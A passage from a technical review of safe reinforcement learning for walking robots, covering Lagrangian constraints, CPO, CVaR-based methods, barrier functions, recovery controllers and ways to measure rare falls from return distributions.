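This works only if the sum is undiscounted, and most algorithms discount costs in the same way as rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 400 adds only $0.99^{400} \approx 0.018$ to the discounted cost, so a hopper that fell at step 400 in every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.02. Some papers also write the limit as $d/(1-\gamma)$, which makes $d$ an average cost per step. Setting $d = 0.02$ then limits the discounted total to 2, which a robot that can fall only once per episode never reaches.

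### A 2% cap on the two walkers

A policy that randomly chooses the fast walker in a fraction $w$ of episodes and the steady one in the rest falls with probability $0.01 + 0.04w$ and has an average return of $276.2 + 3.8w$. Because the return increases with $w$, the best choice under a 2% cap on the probability of falling is the largest $w$ allowed, 0.25, which gives an average return of 277.15.

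Without the random choice, the learner would always have to use the steady walker and would lose 0.95 points. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the best policy for a constrained problem may be random. Engineers who switch off a policy's randomness after training may therefore end up with one that falls more often than the cap allows.

The standard way to solve such problems is to build the *Lagrangian*,

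$$L(\pi, \kappa) = E[G] - \kappa\,\big(E[C] - d\big), \qquad \kappa \ge 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For any fixed $\kappa$, the term $\kappa d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ is ordinary risk-neutral learning with an extra penalty of $\kappa$ points per fall. The right multiplier is the one that makes this maximum as low as possible. At $\kappa = 50$, the fast walker reaches 278.5. At $\kappa = 200$, the steady walker reaches 278.2. At $\kappa = 95$, both walkers and all their mixtures reach 277.15, which is exactly the best average return under the cap.

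The multiplier also measures how much the average return would rise if the cap were loosened. Raising the cap from 2% to 3% would add 0.95 points to the average return, or 95 points for each additional fall. The table also includes the careful walker, which never falls and has a return of 250.

| Cap on falls | Best policy | Average return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | fast walker | 280 | 0 |
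| 2% | fast walker in 25% of episodes, steady in the rest | 277.15 | 95 |
| 0.5% | steady walker in half, careful in half | 263.1 | 2,620 |

The two positive multipliers are the fall penalties at which the preferred walker changed. Kim and Oh (2022) point out in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* that, in general, adding penalties to the reward amounts to fixing the Lagrange multipliers by hand. With a constraint, the designer fixes the allowed fall rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty.

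An ordinary penalty of 95 per fall would still give the 2% mixture and the fast walker the same penalised return, but a different kind of penalty selects the mixture. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, penalise only the amount by which a risk measure exceeds its limit, and recall the standard result that a large enough weight then gives the same solution as the constraint. For the walkers, one would subtract $\kappa$ times the excess of the fall rate over 2%. The penalty is zero below the cap, and above it, increasing $w$ lowers the penalised return if $\kappa$ is greater than 95. Any such $\kappa$ gives the 25% mixture, so the designer does not need to know the exact threshold. But a simulator cannot deduct this penalty from the return of a single episode, as it can with an ordinary fall penalty, because the excess is a property of the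 whole policy.

### How the multiplier moves during training

A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. After each batch of episodes, it estimates the average cost $\hat C$ and sets

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the robot falls too often and declines once it is within the limit.

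Suppose $\eta = 100$, the estimates are exact, and the learner always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. Starting from $\kappa = 0$, it uses the fast walker, whose excess of 3 percentage points raises the multiplier by 3 at each update. After 32 updates the multiplier is 96 and the learner switches to the steady walker, which lowers it by 1 at each update. From then on, the learner alternates between one update with the fast walker and three with the steady one. It therefore uses the fast walker a quarter of the time, and the average over training matches the best mixture. The final policy does not match it, because it is whichever walker the learner was using when training stopped.

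A neural network changes gradually and may settle on a gait between the two, but its changes lag behind the multiplier's, which can produce similar swings. Estimating the fall rate from small batches adds to these swings. If a policy's fall rate is exactly at a 2% cap, a batch of 100 episodes still has a 13% chance of containing no falls, which would lower the multiplier.

Early training can cause a longer-lasting problem. An untrained robot falls in nearly every episode, which raises the multiplier by 98 per update at the same step size, to 4,900 after 50 updates. Even if the robot never fell again, the multiplier would drop by only 2 per update and take about 2,400 updates to return to 95. Until then, the fall penalty is far larger than the cap requires, with side effects that include robots standing still. Kim and Oh report that one Lagrangian method became overly conservative after many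 early violations, and that in some tasks it produced policies that did not move.

A smaller step size would limit this build-up, but the multiplier would then respond more slowly when the robot falls too often. Yang and colleagues usually choose a larger step size for the multiplier than for the networks, because a slow multiplier took too long to make the policy safe. If no policy can meet the cap, the multiplier rises without limit, however small the steps are.

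### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues proposed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) in 2017 as an alternative to a slowly moving multiplier. At each update, CPO estimates how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost, and picks the best change predicted to stay within the limit (Kim and Oh, 2023, *TRC*).

The prediction uses *advantages*. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more future return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ than if it follows its current policy $\pi$ there. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the same difference for future cost. With $\rho = \pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$, the factor by which a candidate policy $\pi'$ makes an action more or less likely, the update solves

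$$\max_{\pi'} E[\rho A] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C_\pi] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}E[\rho A_C] \le \bar d, \quad E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')\big] \le \delta .$$

The averages are over states and actions that the current policy produces. $E[C_\pi]$ is that policy's expected discounted cost, and $\bar d$ is the cost limit. The last condition defines the *trust region*. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in their choice of actions, and the limit $\delta$ keeps the candidate close enough to the current policy for the predictions to be fairly accurate.

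To make this solvable for a large network, CPO treats the objective and the cost limit as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic. It solves the simplified problem, collects new episodes and repeats. When no policy within the trust region meets the limit, CPO reduces cost as far as the trust region allows, without trying to improve return. If a walker fell in 5% of episodes, the cap was 2% and each update could lower the rate by at most half a percentage point, CPO would use about six updates in a row solely to reduce falls before it could work on return again.

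CPO recalculates the trade-off at each update, so many early falls do not leave it with an inflated multiplier. It still relies on estimated costs and simplified predictions, so an update can exceed the limit.

### Does an average limit miss the worst episodes?

The usual objection to constraints of this kind is that a limit on the expected cost does not restrict how bad the worst episodes are, which is also why Oh uses risk measures. Yang and colleagues add that if two policies are within the limit, the learner will choose the one with the higher return even if its cost varies more.

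This objection does not apply to a cost that is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Two policies with the same expected cost then have the same fall probability $p$, and the variance of the cost is $p(1-p)$ for both. The worst that can happen in an episode is one fall, and the limit on expected cost already restricts how often that happens. Limiting the CVaR of this cost, its average over the fraction $\alpha$ of episodes with the highest cost, is equivalent to limiting the fall probability. The CVaR equals $p/\alpha$ when $p$ is below $\alpha$, so capping the 5% CVaR at 0.4 means capping falls at 2% of episodes.

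The objection applies when costs are graded or can recur. Suppose the cost in HalfCheetah is 1 for every step that the robot spends on its back. One policy spends 20 steps on its back in every episode. Another stays upright in 98% of episodes and spends all 1,000 steps on its back in the other 2%. Both have an expected cost of 20, but their 5% CVaRs are 20 and 400. Policies could differ in the same way under a cost based on impact force, which varied widely between falls in the SafeFall simulations. For costs like these, a designer who wants to prevent rare, very bad episodes needs to limit the tail of the cost distribution.

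### Limits on CVaR

Yang and colleagues' method, *Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic* (WCSAC), replaces the expected cost with its CVaR. It extends soft actor-critic, the algorithm with an entropy bonus, with a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the distribution of future cost. A Lagrange multiplier increases when the predicted CVaR exceeds the limit and decreases otherwise.

In its simpler form, the safety critic learns only the mean $Q_C$ and variance $V_C$ of the future cost and assumes a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. CVaR then has the closed form

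$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = Q_C + k_\alpha\sqrt{V_C}, \qquad k_\alpha = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At the 5% level, $k_\alpha$ is about 2.06.

A fall indicator is either 0 or 1, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. For the fast walker, its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.218, so the Gaussian formula estimates the mean cost over the worst 5% of episodes as $0.05 + 2.06 \times 0.218 \approx 0.5$. The true value is 1, because all of those episodes contain a fall.

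| Fall rate | True 5% CVaR of cost | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A designer who set the CVaR limit at 0.4 to cap falls at 2% could get a policy that falls in about 3.3% of episodes, the rate at which the Gaussian estimate reaches 0.4. One remedy is to replace 2.06 with $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha} \approx 4.36$, the factor in the lower bound on the CVaR of returns. The new estimate is never below the true CVaR of the cost, whatever the distribution. It is exact for the fast walker but gives 0.44 instead of 0.20 for the steady one, so it would rule out some acceptable policies.

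Yang and colleagues' remedy is a second version of the safety critic that learns the quantiles of the cost and averages the highest ones. They compared it with the Gaussian version in a toy game in which an agency sends spies on missions. Bolder missions bring more information but leave more traces, which count as the cost. When each spy completed 100 missions, the total cost was approximately normal, and both versions met the limit on the 10% CVaR. In a second variant, spies who had gathered too little after five missions retired early, so the costs split into a low group and a high group. The Gaussian version then exceeded the limit, while the quantile version met it at every level tested. Early termination can split a walking robot's costs in a similar way, because a robot that falls early has little time to accumulate per-step costs.

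WCSAC also applies its limit at every state the robot visits, whereas a basic constrained MDP applies one limit to the whole episode. If WCSAC's limit were strictly enforced with a fall cost, no policy that ever stumbles could satisfy it, because a robot that is already toppling has a predicted cost near 1. In practice, WCSAC adjusts the multiplier using an average over stored states, which makes the effective limit harder to interpret.

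Kim and Oh's *trust region CVaR* (TRC), published in 2022, combines the Gaussian formula with CPO's update. CPO predicts how a candidate policy changes the expected cost. TRC must also predict the expected square of the cost, since the variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean. Kim and Oh derived a bound on how much the expected square can change between two policies, and from it a bound on CVaR. They then dropped the terms that depend on the distance between the policies, reasoning that the trust region keeps them small. In navigation tasks that involved avoiding hazards and obstacles, including one with a wheeled robot, TRC satisfied its constraints and performed 1.93 times as well as the methods they compared it with.

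The off-policy version, which reuses data from earlier policies, is more relevant to falls because Kim and Oh tested it on Walker2D and HalfCheetah. They gave Walker2D a cost that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the robot's centre of mass drops, reaching one half at a height of 0.5 metres. In HalfCheetah, the cost reaches one half when the torso tilts by 45 degrees. Episodes continued after a fall, so a robot on the ground kept incurring cost. They compared a limit on the expected cost with a limit on the 12.5% CVaR. Under the Gaussian assumption, this CVaR is 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, and 95% of episodes stay below it.

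A CVaR limit should have its best chance to help when costs are graded and repeated and episodes don't end early. Over five training runs per method, it led to fewer violations than the expected-cost limit in HalfCheetah, but the expected-cost limit scored higher on reward divided by one plus the number of violations. In Walker2D, the two had similar numbers of violations, which Kim and Oh attribute to unstable dynamics that make the constraint hard to satisfy at all. A violation was a time step with a cost of at least one half, so a single long fall could count hundreds of times, and the results don't include a fall rate.

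They also argue that limits on expected cost are not enough to prevent failures. As evidence, they cite a test on physical wheeled robots in which the robot trained with CPO failed and those trained with either version of TRC had no failures. The test had ten episodes per method, which is little evidence for a difference in failure rates.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO), which uses a constraint but no separate cost function. CPPO maximises the average return while requiring the average return of the worst episodes to stay above a threshold, so the designer must again express safety in points of reward. For mixtures of the two walkers, a 2% cap on falls corresponds to a 5% CVaR of the return of at least 128, because that CVaR is 280 with no falls and drops by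 76 points for each percentage point of falls.

CPPO's threshold also changes during training. Ying and colleagues set it to the average return of the worst episodes in the previous batch, and this average covers a larger share of episodes than the constraint does. The learner must therefore keep improving on its recent worst results, but the method does not guarantee a fixed level of safety at the end of training.

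Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method to compare CPPO with ordinary PPO, the algorithm it extends. In Hopper, CPPO's average return was 3,145, compared with 2,726 for PPO, and the standard deviation between training runs was 158, compared with 886. In Walker2D, CPPO averaged 3,194 and PPO 2,946. CPPO also kept a higher return in several tasks when the researchers changed the robot's mass or added noise to its measurements. Fewer early terminations could explain the Hopper result, but the researchers did not report falls. The lower standard deviation measures consistency between training runs, not between episodes of one policy.

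### Checking safety at every step

A constraint on the trained policy does not prevent falls while the robot is learning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for WCSAC. Two alternatives are to check each command before the robot executes it and to intervene when the robot is close to falling.

A *barrier function* $h(x)$ assigns each state $x$ a number that is positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not, such as the distance to an obstacle. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, require that every command satisfy

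$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(h(x_{t+1})\big) \ge \zeta\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \zeta < 1,$$

where CVaR is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible next states. With $\zeta = 0.8$, a robot 1 metre from an obstacle may choose only steps after which its distance averages at least 0.8 metres in the worst cases. At 10 centimetres, the worst cases must average at least 8. The robot can approach, but it has to slow down as it does.

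If the condition holds at every step, applying it repeatedly shows that the nested CVaR of $h$ after $t$ steps is at least $\zeta^t h(x_0)$, so it is never negative if the robot starts safe. Collisions are still possible, because an average over bad outcomes can be positive even when a few of them are negative.

Ahmadi and colleagues use the condition as a filter on an existing controller. At each step, a program finds the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies the condition, so safe commands pass through unchanged. The paper's formula for computing CVaR has a sign error that matters for implementation, because it makes the formula average the best outcomes instead of the worst. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for returns gives the intended average. With the paper's linear robot model and linear barrier functions, it also makes the search for a command a convex problem, which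 is easier to solve than the one the paper describes.

They applied the method to a two-legged robot by approximating its walk with a simple linear model in which each command sets the length of the next step. The robot entered an unsafe region when it had no barrier function and when the barrier function used the average outcome, but it stayed out when the function used CVaR. The unsafe regions were obstacles on the ground, so the experiment tested where the robot walked, not whether it stayed upright.

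A barrier function against falls would be harder to design. Torso height would not work, because it can still be well above the limit after the robot has left the viability kernel. The function would have to turn negative at or before the kernel's edge, and most of the difficulty is in finding that edge for a walking robot.

### A recovery policy that takes over

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) approximated the edge of the safe region with a few hand-set limits. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy returns the robot to a stable stance. For a simulated Laikago, a 24-kilogram quadruped, the recovery policy took over when the body's height left the range from 0.4 to 0.55 metres, when it tilted by more than 15 degrees, or when it moved sideways or rolled too fast. The robot counted as fallen only when its body dropped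 below 0.1 metres, which left the recovery policy some room to act.

Returning control as soon as the robot was back inside these limits could lead to constant switching. The system therefore used a simplified physical model to predict the next $w$ steps under the learner, and returned control only if the robot would stay inside the limits throughout. The learner lost 1 point of reward for every step that the recovery policy was in control, which encouraged it to avoid interventions. The method thus combines an override with a penalty for interventions rather than falls.

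The team tested four tasks and reported, on average, 48.6% fewer falls in simulation than with the comparison methods. One of those methods was Recovery RL, an earlier system that switches policies when a learned safety critic predicts danger. The results below cover about 13,600 training episodes of the *catwalk* task, in which the robot had to walk with its left and right feet close together. Each prediction step is 0.016 seconds.

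| Method | Falls in training | Steps under the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Predicting 20 steps ahead cut the fall rate from about 4% of training episodes to 1.5%, but it nearly doubled the number of interventions and slightly lowered the reward. Stricter limits on sideways speed and rolling gave a worse trade-off, since the strictest setting still had 275 falls and the reward dropped to 677. The comparison of limits is fairly uncertain because the paper lists the standard deviation of falls for the same default setting as 34 in one place and 234 in another.

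The other tasks were harder, and the robot fell in 7.2% of training episodes while learning to balance on two legs and in 9.5% while learning to pace, which means moving the legs on each side together. The team traced many of the pacing falls to the sudden change of gait when the recovery policy took over, so the intervention itself can destabilise the robot.

The team ran the physical tests on a Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram quadruped. They replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional model-based controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on the real robot. They also turned off the prediction to save computing time, and let the recovery controller run for one second whenever it took over.

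| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps under the recovery controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | from 20% to near 0% | 34% less energy |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first batch | feet 40.9% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | fewer than 5 | from 82.5% to 67.5% | up to 4 jumps instead of 2 |

These are good results for learning on a real robot, where every fall can cause damage and someone has to set the robot upright. They support the general design of pairing a learner with a protective controller, but they don't test the learned recovery policy or the prediction rule examined in the simulations. In the catwalk task, Recovery RL also had no falls in its first batch, but its recovery policy controlled the robot for 75.6% of the steps, which left the learner little chance to practise.

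The recovery controller helped the learner throughout training, so the absence of falls does not show that the learner can stay upright alone. By the end of the two-leg task, the controller still controlled the robot for about two thirds of the steps, so the robot would probably fall if an engineer removed the controller after training.

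## Does a wide spread of returns identify the policies that fall?

A wide spread of returns does not show that a policy falls, and a policy that falls constantly can have less spread than one that almost never falls. Methods that penalise spread are based on the assumption that steadier returns mean fewer falls. Cantelli's inequality supports this assumption when the average return is high and the variance is very low.

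### Policies with misleading spreads

A robot that falls on its first step in every episode has no variance in its returns, and training can produce a policy close to this. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes several policies for the four-legged ANYmal that were trained in a neural-network simulator and then tested in an ordinary physics simulator. In the physics simulator, one policy stood still and never fell, while another fell in every episode. Both presumably had fairly steady returns.

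The walker that matches the fast walker's average and standard deviation without falling, by returning 192.8 or 367.2 with equal probability, could not exist in BipedalWalker, where the highest possible return is only a little over 300. A ceiling of this kind limits how much spread a robot can have without very bad episodes. If all returns lie between $m$ and $M$, then $(M-G)(G-m)$ is never negative, and averaging it over episodes gives

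$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le (M-\mu)(\mu-m).$$

If a robot's returns average 280 and never exceed 300 or drop below 0, their variance is at most $20 \times 280 = 5{,}600$, which is a standard deviation of 75. The fast walker's standard deviation is 87, so some of its returns must be negative, which in this task nearly always means a fall. This conclusion is sensitive to the exact ceiling. If the ceiling were 310, the limit would be 92, and the fast walker would be below it. A robot can also reach a standard deviation of 75 without falling, by freezing at the start and scoring 0 in one episode out of 15 and scoring 300 in the rest.

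In Hopper, a policy that falls less often can even have a wider spread of returns. Suppose one policy falls at step 950 in half of its episodes and another falls at step 200 in 1% of them, and both score 3,000 when they don't fall. The first policy's returns are 2,850 and 3,000, with a standard deviation of 75. The second policy's standard deviation is 239, although it falls only one fiftieth as often.

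### Falls too rare to appear in a test

If a walker falls in 0.1% of episodes, loses 400 points each time, and its returns don't otherwise vary, the standard deviation of those returns is only about 12.6. A test of 100 episodes would contain no fall about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$), and the measured standard deviation would then be zero. With one fall it would be about 40, so no test of this length could give a figure close to the true one.

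A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about $3/\varepsilon$ episodes, where $\varepsilon$ is the fall rate, because $(1-\varepsilon)^{3/\varepsilon} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. For a rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a much lower rate when they trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The median of their five trained policies fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test with a 95% chance of seeing a fall would take about 330,000 episodes, more than the training itself, which used fewer than 300,000. If each fall lost 400 points, falls at this rate would add a standard deviation of only 1.2 points to the returns.

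They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 policies saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. It had still not identified the best policies after 500,000 episodes. A comparison of return variances would have had the same problem, because an unseen fall adds nothing to the measured variance.

Uesato and colleagues' solution was to test the robot mostly from starting poses that were likely to make it fall. They trained a network $f$ to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose, using records from earlier stages of training, when the policy fell far more often. The evaluation then worked as follows:

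1. Draw a starting pose at random and keep it with probability $\sqrt{f}$. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the policy from the pose and record whether it falls.
3. Count each fall as $1/\sqrt{f}$ falls, to correct for how often the procedure keeps such poses.
4. Divide the total by the number of episodes and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary poses.

A pose with a predicted risk of 4% passes the first step 20% of the time, so a fall from it counts as 5 falls. A pose with a predicted risk of 0.01% passes 1% of the time, so a fall from it counts as 100. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as $f$ is never zero for a pose that can lead to a fall.

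This form of importance sampling estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. To find a single fall, the team always tested the pose with the highest predicted risk from a random set, which cut the median number of episodes from 110,000 to 33. The approach depends on the finished policy failing in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. If training has replaced the old weaknesses with new ones, the predictor will not direct testing to them.

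Failure rates this low are still a practical problem. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated Unitree Go2, a small quadruped, failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs before further training and 1.5 times afterwards. If each failure lost 400 points, the standard deviation due to failures would drop from 7.6 to 4.8. If successful runs had a standard deviation of 20 points, the total would drop only from 21.4 to 20.6, even though the robot failed less than half as often. He and colleagues measured the failure rate with importance sampling, whose main weakness is that uneven weights reduce the information a set of trials provides. In their separate test on a physical robot arm, the weights were so uneven that 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

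Predicting the return distribution with a learned model still requires observing falls. The recordings used to train the simulators in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* contained 10,000 time steps and no falls. In one group of these simulators, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of ordinary physics simulation. A return distribution calculated from the learned simulators would have had almost no left tail.

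### Skewness and left-tail probability

The standard deviation does not depend on whether the unusual returns are high or low. *Skewness* does:

$$\mathrm{Skew}(G) = \frac{E\big[(G-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}.$$

Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation, so a long left tail makes the skewness negative and a long right tail makes it positive. The walker that returns 192.8 or 367.2 and the fast walker have the same average return and standard deviation, but the first has a skewness of zero and the fast walker has a skewness of −4.1.

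However, a policy that falls less often can have a more negative skewness. For a two-valued return whose lower value has probability $p$, the skewness is $-(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which becomes more negative as falls become rarer. The steady walker's skewness is −9.8, so choosing the policy with the skewness closest to zero would favour the fast walker. Skewness also doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so a robot that occasionally loses 5 points has the same skewness as one that loses 400 equally often.

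*Left-tail probability* is easier to interpret. Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, define it as

$$\mathrm{LTP}(G) = P\big(0 \le G < \tfrac12\,\mathrm{mode}(G)\big),$$

where the mode is the most common return. They estimate the mode by sorting returns into 100 equal intervals and taking the middle of the fullest one. The measure is then the share of returns below half the usual level. The formula assumes that returns are not negative, so for BipedalWalker one has to count points from a floor of −100 instead of from zero. This gives the table below.

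| Policy | Falls | Average | Standard deviation | Skewness | Left-tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walker | 5% | 280 | 87.2 | −4.1 | 5% |
| Steady walker | 1% | 276.2 | 37.8 | −9.8 | 1% |
| Returns 192.8 or 367.2 | 0% | 280 | 87.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Freezes in 1 episode out of 15 | 0% | 280 | 74.8 | −3.5 | 6.7% |
| Loses 400 points in rare falls | 0.1% | 299.6 | 12.6 | −31.6 | 0.1% |
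| Always falls at once | 100% | −100 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Left-tail probability equals the fall rate for both of the original walkers, but it counts freezing as a fall and gives a perfect score to the robot that always falls. Any policy that falls in most episodes can get the same score, because a fall is then the usual result. In Hopper, left-tail probability also misses nearly every fall in the second half of an episode, since the robot has already earned more than half of its normal return. A simulator can record falls directly, so there is little reason to infer them from any of these statistics once enough have occurred to count. The return distribution would be more useful if it could be used to predict falls before any had occurred.

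### Policies one update away from a fall

Rahn and colleagues looked for fragile policies by measuring the post-update return distribution, which shows how returns vary after a single training update to the policy.

They trained policies with three common algorithms, PPO, soft actor-critic and TD3. The last two learn from a store of past experience. They trained each algorithm 20 times and saved 10 policies per run, for a total of 600. They then made 1,000 independent updates from each saved policy and ran every updated version for 1,000 time steps. The main experiments used Brax, a fast physics simulator with its own versions of Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot.

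Policies with similar average returns after an update often had very different standard deviations, skewness and left-tail probabilities. For some policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its usual level. The difference was also visible in how the robots moved. Two hoppers trained by soft actor-critic had similar returns, but one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster and often failed after an update. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and was very stable. They resemble the fast and steady walkers, except that the hopper's failures followed changes to the network.

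To find out how the low returns arose, Rahn and colleagues chose ten TD3 policies per task with a left-tail probability above zero. For each, they compared one updated version that still did well with one whose return had dropped below half the usual level. The two versions earned reward at nearly the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In Walker2D the misstep ended the episode. In HalfCheetah the robot got stuck in a position that earned very little reward, although it sometimes recovered. The update therefore left most of the gait intact. Because the failing versions all had returns below half the usual level, the comparison would have missed most falls late in an episode.

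*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a theorem that helps explain how such small changes can have large effects. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical trajectories grows like $e^{\lambda t}$ over $t$ steps, while discounting reduces the weight of later rewards like $\gamma^t$. If $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$, the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect, and the return can change abruptly with the network's parameters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this condition holds when the gap doubles in fewer than about 69 steps. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and rewards, so it applies only loosely to a robot whose feet strike the ground and whose episodes end at a fall.

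Rahn and colleagues then used the post-update distribution to make policies steadier. Their procedure runs TD3 as usual but checks every proposed update:

1. Apply many different single updates to the current policy, run the results, and calculate the CVaR of their returns.
2. Make the proposed update, and calculate the same CVaR around the new policy.
3. Keep the new policy if its CVaR is no more than a small tolerance below the old one. Otherwise, restore the old policy and the stored data.

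The procedure uses CVaR, an average of the worst returns, because a uniformly bad policy, such as one that makes the robot fall every time, can have a left-tail probability of zero. Averaging the worst 10% of returns gave the best balance between stability and performance. Over 40 updates, the procedure reduced left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did. However, it takes a lot of computation because every check requires running a set of updated policies, and 40 updates is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands in a normal training run.

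Steadier policies were often nearby in parameter space. When the team averaged the parameters of a fragile and a stable policy from the same training run, the mixtures usually kept a good return, but mixtures of policies from different runs often failed completely.

None of this measured how an unchanged policy's returns vary between episodes, as the team points out. For the main experiments, they always started the robot from the same pose and used a deterministic policy and simulator. Each policy therefore had only one possible return and zero variance, whether or not its gait was stable.

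A policy's fall rate does not necessarily rise with its sensitivity to updates. If further updates no longer changed the fast walker, it would have no variation between updates but would still fall in 5% of episodes. The next update could also ruin the policy of a robot that never falls. The width of the post-update distribution also depends on the size of the update. The learning rate, which scales each update, was nearly nine times as high for PPO as for the other two algorithms, so differences between the algorithms may not reflect differences in their gaits.

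Another experiment suggests that a policy's fragility depends only partly on its gait. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the commands of TD3 policies. In Walker2D, the copies' average returns correlated with the originals' at 0.97, but the left-tail probabilities of the two groups correlated at only 0.22. In HalfCheetah, the left-tail correlation was 0.98. Two networks can apparently walk about equally well but respond very differently to an update. However, the copies also used a different kind of update from the originals, which may explain some of the mismatch.

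Rahn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a policy with a narrow post-update distribution may also cope better with unexpected disturbances after training. This is plausible because a push and a changed command can both move the robot out of a stable gait. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes policy updates from disturbances after training. It studies disturbances to the state under a finished policy, which can also greatly reduce total reward.

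### Penalising skewness and kurtosis

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to narrow the post-update distribution without repeatedly sampling it. They gave PPO a distributional critic and subtracted a penalty from each command's advantage. The penalty was proportional to either the skewness of the predicted distribution or its *kurtosis*, $E[(Z-EZ)^4]/\sigma^4$, where $Z$ is the predicted return. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has rare, extreme values on either side.

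Each method was used to train ten policies on each of four Brax tasks. The table shows the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over the ten policies.

| Task | PPO | Rahn and colleagues' rejection method | Distributional critic alone | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
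| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% in Walker2D and Hopper, with similar evaluation returns. In HalfCheetah, it increased the spread by more than half. A distributional critic without a penalty made Walker2D much less steady, so predicting the whole distribution does not by itself stabilise training.

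Jabs and colleagues attribute the exception to how closely the ordinary critic's predictions follow the actual returns after an update. The correlation was 0.74 in HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 in the other tasks, so PPO may have needed a correction less there. Four tasks are too few to establish this. HalfCheetah also differs from Hopper and Walker2D in that a fall does not end the episode, which could matter just as much.

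It is also unclear how the penalties work. The published formula subtracts the signed skewness, which is negative for a left tail, so it raises the advantage in states where a very low return is possible. The penalty also depends only on the state, and in a plain policy gradient, subtracting the same amount for every command in a state does not change the average update. Unless the code differs from the formula, any benefit must come indirectly, for instance from changing the noise or size of PPO's updates.

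As a measure of falls, kurtosis has the same drawback as skewness. For a two-valued return it is $1/\big(p(1-p)\big) - 3$, which is about 18 for the fast walker and 98 for the steady one. If a robot falls in half of its episodes, its returns have a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible.

Jabs and colleagues reported the final returns and the spread between updates, but did not count falls. Their results are therefore evidence about the stability of training, not about how often the finished robots fall.

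### Caution that depends on the predicted spread

Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao (2025), in *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, did measure falls while using the spread of predicted returns to control training. They taught a Unitree Go2 to walk on its hind legs, which leaves its front legs free to push or carry things. Their method uses PPO with a distributional critic and the Wang measure, whose parameter $\beta$ is positive for risk aversion and negative for risk seeking. They set it during training with

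$$\beta_t = -0.2\,\Big(1 - e^{-(t/T)/\mathrm{CV}_t}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

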